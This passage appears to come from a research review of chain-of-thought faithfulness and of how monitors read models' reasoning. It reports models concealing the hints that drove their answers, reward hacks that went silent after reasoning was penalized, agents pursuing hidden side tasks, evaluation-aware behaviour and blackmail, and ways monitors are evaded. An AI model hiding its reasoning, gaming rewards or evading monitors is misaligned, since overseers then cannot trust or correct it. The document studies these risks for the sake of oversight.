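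The disclosure rates also don't show how often a hint changes the answer. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed hints 68.3% of the time, far more often than Seed-1.6-Flash. But it switched to the hinted answer 1,308 times, compared with 612 for Seed, so it had more undisclosed switches in total, about 415 compared with 369.

### Why one model can score 39% or 95%

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate is 39% in Chen, Benton and colleagues' study and 59% in Chua and Evans's study for the professor hint. In Young's data it is 75% or 95%, depending on which judge evaluates the chains of thought.

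*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. A keyword search found disclosure in 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also judged the chains that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint, which gave 69.7%. The 74.4% may be wrong, because the keyword results broken down by hint average about 82%. The other two figures are consistent with their breakdowns.

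The methods' results differed most on the professor hint. The keyword search and panel together found disclosure in 97.3% of cases, while Claude found it in 53.9%. Only the search and panel found disclosure in 883 cases, and only Claude found it in 2. Nearly every chain mentioned the professor, but many didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The choice of judge also changes the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B comes first with the search and panel but seventh with Claude.

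The disclosure rate also depends on the hints. Young's hints are more explicit than those of Chen, Benton and colleagues, and one tells the model to use a leaked answer. With Claude as judge, the disclosure rate was 79.4% for that hint but 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the hinted answer in an earlier conversation. The leaked-answer hint influenced the answer about five times as often, so it counts for more in the overall rate. Weighting the five text hints equally would lower that rate from 69.7% to 63.3%.

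Most of these hints point to wrong answers. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint may agree with the model's own reasoning, which leaves less to explain.

The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for an explanation. Prompted reasoning is part of the reply, while trained reasoning usually comes before it. Trained models may therefore seem more faithful partly because their reasoning is being compared with text meant for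 a user.

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 essay, objects to this approach because no explanation can list everything that influenced an answer, and notes that we don't expect such completeness from people. The objection is weaker against the hint test, which checks whether the reasoning mentions a single factor that changed the answer. But it is a good reason not to treat every omission as deception.

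We may also learn little from the hint test about influences that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful answers to pairs of related questions that contained no artificial hints. DeepSeek-R1 answered 5.3% of pairs unfaithfully, and ChatGPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, 7.0%. That gap is much smaller than the one between R1 and ordinary models in the hint test.

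### A model trained to use hints silently

Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used RL to train a small instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, to exploit hints without mentioning them. It answered 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly with hints and 38% without. Its chains of thought gave plausible reasons for the answers and never mentioned a hint. So training can produce convincing chains that conceal what determined the answer. They set out to create this behavior, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

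Singhal and Kumar then looked for signs of the concealment inside the model, using small networks that other researchers had trained to reproduce the original model's activations. Where those networks failed to reproduce the retrained model's activations, its computation had presumably changed. The largest changes were in layers 20 to 23. The pattern was almost the same for correct and wrong hints (a correlation of 0.971), which Singhal and Kumar take as proof that the model conceals hints whatever they contain. But only about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints, and the method couldn't separate that part from harmless changes in format. Those other changes could produce the high correlation by themselves.

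### Steering a model to mention the hint

No experiment in this section runs a hint test on a model whose reasoning was induced by a steering vector. The steered chains from He and colleagues are short and come from instruction-tuned models, so I expect them to disclose hints about as rarely as prompted chains do. Researchers have instead tried to steer models to disclose what influenced their answers.

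Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) report in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* that steering reasoning models recovered disclosure in up to 46% of cases, with side effects below 5%. Nguyen and colleagues explain that this recovery rate covers only chains that did not disclose what influenced the answer without steering. Chains that stop disclosing it under steering count as side effects.

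Both numbers are necessary because a vector that merely disturbed the chains could also have a high recovery rate. In Nguyen and colleagues' results for Gemma-3 12B with a professor hint on GPQA, 45% of chains didn't mention the hint before steering. Steering made 22% of all chains start mentioning it, a recovery rate of 49%. But another 16% stopped mentioning it, so the net gain was only 6 points.

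They tested three instruction-tuned models and found a reliable increase only in the largest, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor hint, mentions rose by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6 on GPQA. They chose the steering layer separately for each setting, so the differences between datasets could partly come from the choice of layer.

Where steering worked, a vector built from one hint or dataset usually did about as well on others as a vector built for them. The team also optimized a vector to make the model resolve to consider the hints in the problem, without naming a specific one, which had a similar effect. Its direction was almost unrelated to that of the vectors made by averaging activations, so there may be several ways to make a model mention hints.

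*Analysing CoT alignment in thinking LLMs*, a small experiment with about 50 examples of each kind, steered a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports that with enough steering, every response was either correct or admitted the bias early in the chain of thought. This result combines two effects, because a correct response may mean that the bias no longer affected the answer.

### Training a model to admit influence

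In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to admit an influence only when it was real. They ran each question with and without a hint. A second "simulator" model read the hinted question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicted what the first model would answer without the hint. They counted the chain of thought as faithful if the prediction was right. A false admission counts against it because it leads the simulator to wrongly predict that the answer would change without the hint.

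When a chain failed, the original model rewrote it to state the hint's influence, and the researchers kept the rewrite if the simulator then predicted correctly. They trained the model toward the faithful chains and away from the unfaithful ones. On SNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of real influences before training and 87% afterward. It wrongly inferred an influence less than 3% of the time.

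To combine the two kinds of error, Hase and Potts use the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A model scores zero if it always admits influence or never does. On MMLU, training raised Qwen3-235B's score by about 36 points, while the best prompt, which described the test to the model, raised it by 11. Rewriting reasoning chains also worked better than RL alone on unfamiliar hints (81% compared with about 67%) and barely changed their length. So admitting influence doesn't require the long chains that reasoning models write.

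The training didn't generalize to every kind of hint. The score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. In another variation, the model had to describe how a hint it hadn't seen would affect it, and it could only guess which hint to discuss. This result suggests that the training works best when the relevant influence is visible in the prompt.

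### Does an admission report a cause?

Steering might help a model report what influenced its answer, or it might only make the model talk about hints more. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B, the share of hinted answers on MMLU whose chains left out the hint fell from 31% to 5%. The steering barely changed how often the model followed the hint, which counts against the idea that it worked by making the hint more persuasive. But these results don't show that whether the model mentions a hint depends on whether the hint influenced its answer.

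Their published rates make a rough check possible. These are my estimates of how often the chains mentioned the professor, before and after steering:

| Dataset | When the model chose the hinted answer | When it chose another answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69% → 95% | 59% → 86% |
| GPQA | 61% → 63% | 43% → 60% |

On MMLU, mentions of the hint rose by about the same amount whether or not the model chose the hinted answer. On GPQA, nearly all the increase came when the model didn't choose it, as Nguyen and colleagues also note. Steering seems more to have made the model mention the hint in general than to have made it better at reporting the hint's influence. The extra mentions may still be true, since a chain can mention the professor's opinion and reject it. But if every mention counted as an admission of influence, steering would have lowered the G-mean on MMLU from about 0.53 to 0.36.

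A proper control needs the model's answer without the hint. Suppose the hint in the basketball problem says 40:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | What an accurate chain does |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 40 | Admits that the hint changed the answer |
| 40 | 40 | Doesn't claim that the hint changed the answer |
| 48 | 48 | May mention the hint, but doesn't claim to follow it |

If steering helps the model report causes, admissions should rise when the hint changes the answer from 48 to 40 and stay rare when the answer is 40 with or without the hint. If steering only encourages admissions, they should rise in both cases. The vector has to be applied both with and without the hint, because it could change the answer by itself. The judge should count an admission only when the model says the hint influenced its answer, not when it just mentions the hint. The test also needs a random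 vector for comparison, as the reliance tests do. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, point out that researchers seldom check whether steering changes only the property they intended.

Hase and Potts's false-alarm rate partly provides this control, but it mixes easy cases with hard ones. Four fifths of their hints pointed to wrong answers, so when a hint had no effect, the model had usually chosen the other option. These cases are easy because claiming to have followed the hint would contradict the answer. In the hard cases, the model agrees with the hint but would have given the same answer without it. A separate false-alarm rate for the hard cases would be much more informative.

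Even an accurate admission may do more than report what influenced the answer. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband said he was saving it, and the prompt includes the user's opinion that the answer is no. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, then argued that eating the donut was only a minor offense and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, said it would defer to the user, and again answered no.

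In the trained version, the sentence stating the decision to defer may produce the answer. A researcher could test this by deleting the sentence. If the answer changed to yes, it would depend on the admission, and training would have moved the hint's influence into the chain. If the answer stayed at no, the hint would still be acting outside the chain, and the sentence would only describe its effect.

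## What this means for monitoring models by their reasoning

AI developers increasingly use models as agents that work alone on long tasks and take actions such as running code. To stop harmful actions, they often use a second language model as a monitor. The monitor typically reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text in which the agent plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

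### What a monitor needs from a chain

A monitor that reads chains of thought works only if the relevant reasoning is in the text and the text affects what the model does. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups to free up disk space. If it never wrote down why it chose those files, the monitor can't find the reason. If it wrote a careful plan and then deleted the backups anyway, the monitor approves a plan the agent didn't follow.

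| What the monitor needs | Test that addresses it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant reasoning is in the chain | Hint test | Influences that nobody planted |
| The chain bears on the action | Early answering, corruption test | Influences that act alongside the chain |
| Both | Share of known misbehavior that a monitor catches with and without the chain | Misbehavior unlike the test cases |

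A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without causing the answer. In the basketball example, the chain in which the model defers to the professor has no effect on the answer, but a monitor could still learn from it exactly what happened.

Reliance matters mainly because a model that can't finish a task without writing down intermediate results has to include them somewhere in the text. A model that answers 48 without a chain has shown only that it can solve a short problem that way, and it may still need one for a task that takes hours. Difficulty had a large effect on reliance in Jia and Mu's experiments, and the evaluation organization METR (2025) cites work by Emmons and colleagues in which chains were more faithful when the task required them.

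Even when a model relies heavily on its written reasoning to do a hard task, that reasoning may not include why the model chose its approach. The model may need hundreds of written steps to carry out a shortcut, but deciding to take the shortcut could be as easy as multiplying twelve by four, so the model might not write that decision down.

### The case for reading chains

Korbak and colleagues argue that when models reason in human language, developers have an unusual opportunity to check that reasoning for intent to misbehave. A model may write out its reasoning because the task is too hard to do without it, or because it tends to do so even when it doesn't have to. They warn that monitors will miss some misbehavior and that the opportunity may be fragile. They recommend that developers monitor chains of thought alongside other safety methods and consider how training choices affect what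 the chains reveal.

Reading a model's reasoning can help monitors a great deal. METR (2026) tested how often monitors caught agents that were secretly working on a side task. Letting the monitors read GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because the monitors already caught it so often from its actions that there was little room to improve.

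Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. An intervention test changes something in the task and checks whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model, much as a hint test does. A process test checks whether the chain reveals how the model reached its result, and an outcome-property test checks whether it reveals some property of the result, such as a flaw. They report that longer chains were usually easier to monitor, that monitors did better with chains than with actions alone, and that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

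When METR told models to pursue a hidden plan, monitors nearly always caught those that reasoned in their trained reasoning mode, but less often caught those prompted to write a chain in ordinary mode. METR suggests that training gives models no incentive to follow instructions about what they write in reasoning mode, so they write the plan down. This favors trained chains for monitoring, but METR had given the models their plans in the prompt. A model with a subtler goal of its own, or one whose training had penalized chains that revealed its plans, might reveal less.

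### Changing what a model does by editing its chain

There is also evidence from trained models that the text affects conduct and doesn't just accompany it. In one set of experiments, researchers edited the chains of three reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1, while the models were still writing. They worked with five kinds of behavior, including blackmail, reward hacking and acting differently during an evaluation. They compared three kinds of edit:

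- replacing a telltale phrase with a sentence written in advance
- inserting such a sentence at random points, on average about every tenth of the chain
- deleting the telltale phrase and having the model write that part again, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appeared

Random insertion generally changed behavior the most. A version of Nemotron had learned to add type hints (labels in computer code) when it thought someone was evaluating it. In one example, it began a sentence in its chain of thought concluding that it was in an evaluation. When the researchers replaced the start of that sentence with a statement that it was in real use, the model wrote code without type hints.

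Insertion also worked better than the best prompt the researchers found, although they chose that prompt after only about five runs per candidate. The inserted sentences may work partly as instructions. If so, the result shows that a model responds to text in its chain of thought, but not that the sentences it writes itself have the same influence.

Having the model rewrite the telltale phrase had no effect in any of the five settings. The researchers think the model was already heading toward the behavior and found other words for it. Monitors that search for particular phrases may therefore miss the behavior, because a phrase can disappear while the behavior stays the same.

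*Thought Branches* found nearly the opposite. Handwritten replacements had little effect, and sentences the model generated itself had much more. Repetition may explain part of the difference, because a model can ignore one odd sentence but may be less able to ignore a claim repeated several times in its chain of thought.

A model's reply can also contradict its chain. The researchers looked at 30 cases in which replacing phrases had not stopped a model from refusing a request. In 25, their search had missed the phrase they wanted to replace. In the other five, the edited chain favored complying, but the model still refused. For monitoring, the worrying case would be the reverse, in which a harmful action follows an acceptable chain.

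### Hard problems without written steps

The strongest reason to trust models' written reasoning on hard tasks is that they can't do those tasks without it, but this reason has become weaker. UK AISI tested how hard a math problem models could solve without written working, measuring difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No model UK AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

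In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers gave the model a broader set of tasks and estimated the task length at which it succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. They estimated 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

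If a model had to write something down after each six-minute stretch of a four-hour task, a monitor would have 40 places to look. With 40-minute stretches, it would have only six. Real tasks don't divide this neatly, and a problem that takes a student 40 minutes may take a model very few steps if it knows the right method. The figures also measure what Astra can do without a chain, and it may still write its steps down when given the chance.

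OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at where this ability comes from. The researchers found that models reason better without a chain when their base models have lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. The main aim of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid this effect while improving their base models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish both measurements for their models.

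Some changes in architecture have the same effect. draganover notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times before producing a token. A late layer's result can therefore return to the early layers without being written down. That would fit Astra's results on the broader set of tasks, where it did much better than earlier models at problems that require sequential steps.

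OpenAI studied a second property, controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning text when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that controllability was low and fell with longer reasoning and with more training after the base-model stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning (RL) and training on text from other models can increase it. Both findings can be true if the effect of later training depends on what it rewards and what text it uses.

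UK AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out unprompted. In a separate test in simulated environments, recent models evaded a monitor that read only their actions more often than earlier models did.

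OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but its direct measurements of Astra agree with them. The model's documentation, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Longer chains are usually easier to monitor, but a drop at equal lengths can't come only from Astra writing less. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper and an OpenAI researcher, said that monitoring chains "has no good substitute now".

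The British institute had predicted some of this in May, when *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) forecast that monitoring would get worse where it depends on models needing to write out their reasoning. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitors depend on had weakened, some faster than expected.

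### When training penalizes what a model writes

Training can also make a model leave out reasoning it would otherwise have written. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google did not use the run for any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

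Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all solutions, and the total number of hacks also rose, so the number of silent hacks grew even faster than their share. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent. If the 26% increase is a fair measure of hacking, the run ended with 126 hacks, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while hacks with some mention fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by hacking-related words would have thought the model was behaving much better.

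In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though there was only one small run of each kind.

Such accidents don't always seem to do this much harm. OpenAI also accidentally graded chains of thought and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected the models' monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer finds the evidence mostly reassuring and thinks it removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The strength and duration of the pressure probably matter a great deal.

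The effects could also spread between models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a new model may partly inherit misleading reasoning if its training starts from an affected model's chains of thought. A distilled model could therefore learn to leave things out of its reasoning even if nobody penalized its own chains.

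Developers can also train in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding chains for carrying information about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the chain C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

The training improved monitorability in all three tested models whose chains had become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor. In models with undamaged chains, the same training made the chain more relevant to the final answer. But a chain can score well by stating what the model is about to do without giving the reason. Such a chain may be enough to block an action, but not to find out what led to it.

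### Monitoring a steered model

A monitor that reads only text has no access to the steering vector. In Yang and colleagues' refusal experiment, the model often complied with the vector on and refused with it off. The prompt and the reasoning chain were the same in both cases, so no monitor could have predicted the difference from the text.

The developer can tell the monitor which vector is active, at which layer and how strongly. That identifies a possible influence but doesn't show how much it mattered. To estimate this, the developer could run the finished text through the same model with the vector off and compare the probability of the action. If the steered model gives a probability of 0.9 to deleting the backups and the unsteered model gives 0.2 after the same chain, the text alone doesn't account for the action. This check takes fairly little computing time, because a model can process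 existing text much faster than it can write it. If the vector was applied only once, the developer would also have to discard the cache, which still carries the vector's effect.

This check would miss cases where the vector works by changing the text, as when it made a model write that Messi is a basketball player. To catch these, the monitor would have to compare the chain's premises with the prompt or other sources. Nobody seems to have tried either check in a monitor.

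Inserted sentences can redirect a model much as a steering vector does, but unlike the vector, they remain in the transcript, where a monitor can read them and an investigator can find them later.

Tests of the unsteered model don't show how well monitoring works after steering. The most useful measurement is probably METR's comparison of catch rates with and without access to the chain. Suppose that before steering, a monitor catches 40% of bad actions from the actions alone and 85% with the chain. If the figures after steering are 55% and 60%, access to the chain now adds only 5 points instead of 45. As in the earlier tests, the developer would also need to steer with a random vector for comparison. A count of false alarms would show whether the monitor is just flagging more of everything.

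A developer would need to repeat the test whenever the vector, its strength or its layer changes, even if the vector has a harmless purpose. The backtracking vector in Kang and colleagues' experiment changed how often GPT-OSS-20B followed an altered number, although no one had designed it to affect reliance.

Evidence that trained models reason faithfully doesn't show that steered base models do. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed a professor's influence on its answers far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, so the tendency to disclose seems to depend on later training. A vector that induces reasoning in a base model might produce the reasoning steps without that tendency.

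It is just as risky to rely on clean results from steered base models when judging a released model whose training might have put pressure on its chains. A base model with a fixed steering vector has never had its chains graded, so it can't have learned to leave things out the way Google's model did. Vectors trained by RL are an exception, since they could cause the same omissions if the reward depended on what the chain contained.

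OpenAI's result on perplexity is the one most likely to apply to steered models too. If a model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning comes largely from the base model, it has that ability whether a prompt, a steering vector or training triggers the chain of thought. A much stronger base model, when steered, would then depend less on its chains of thought, however careful they look.
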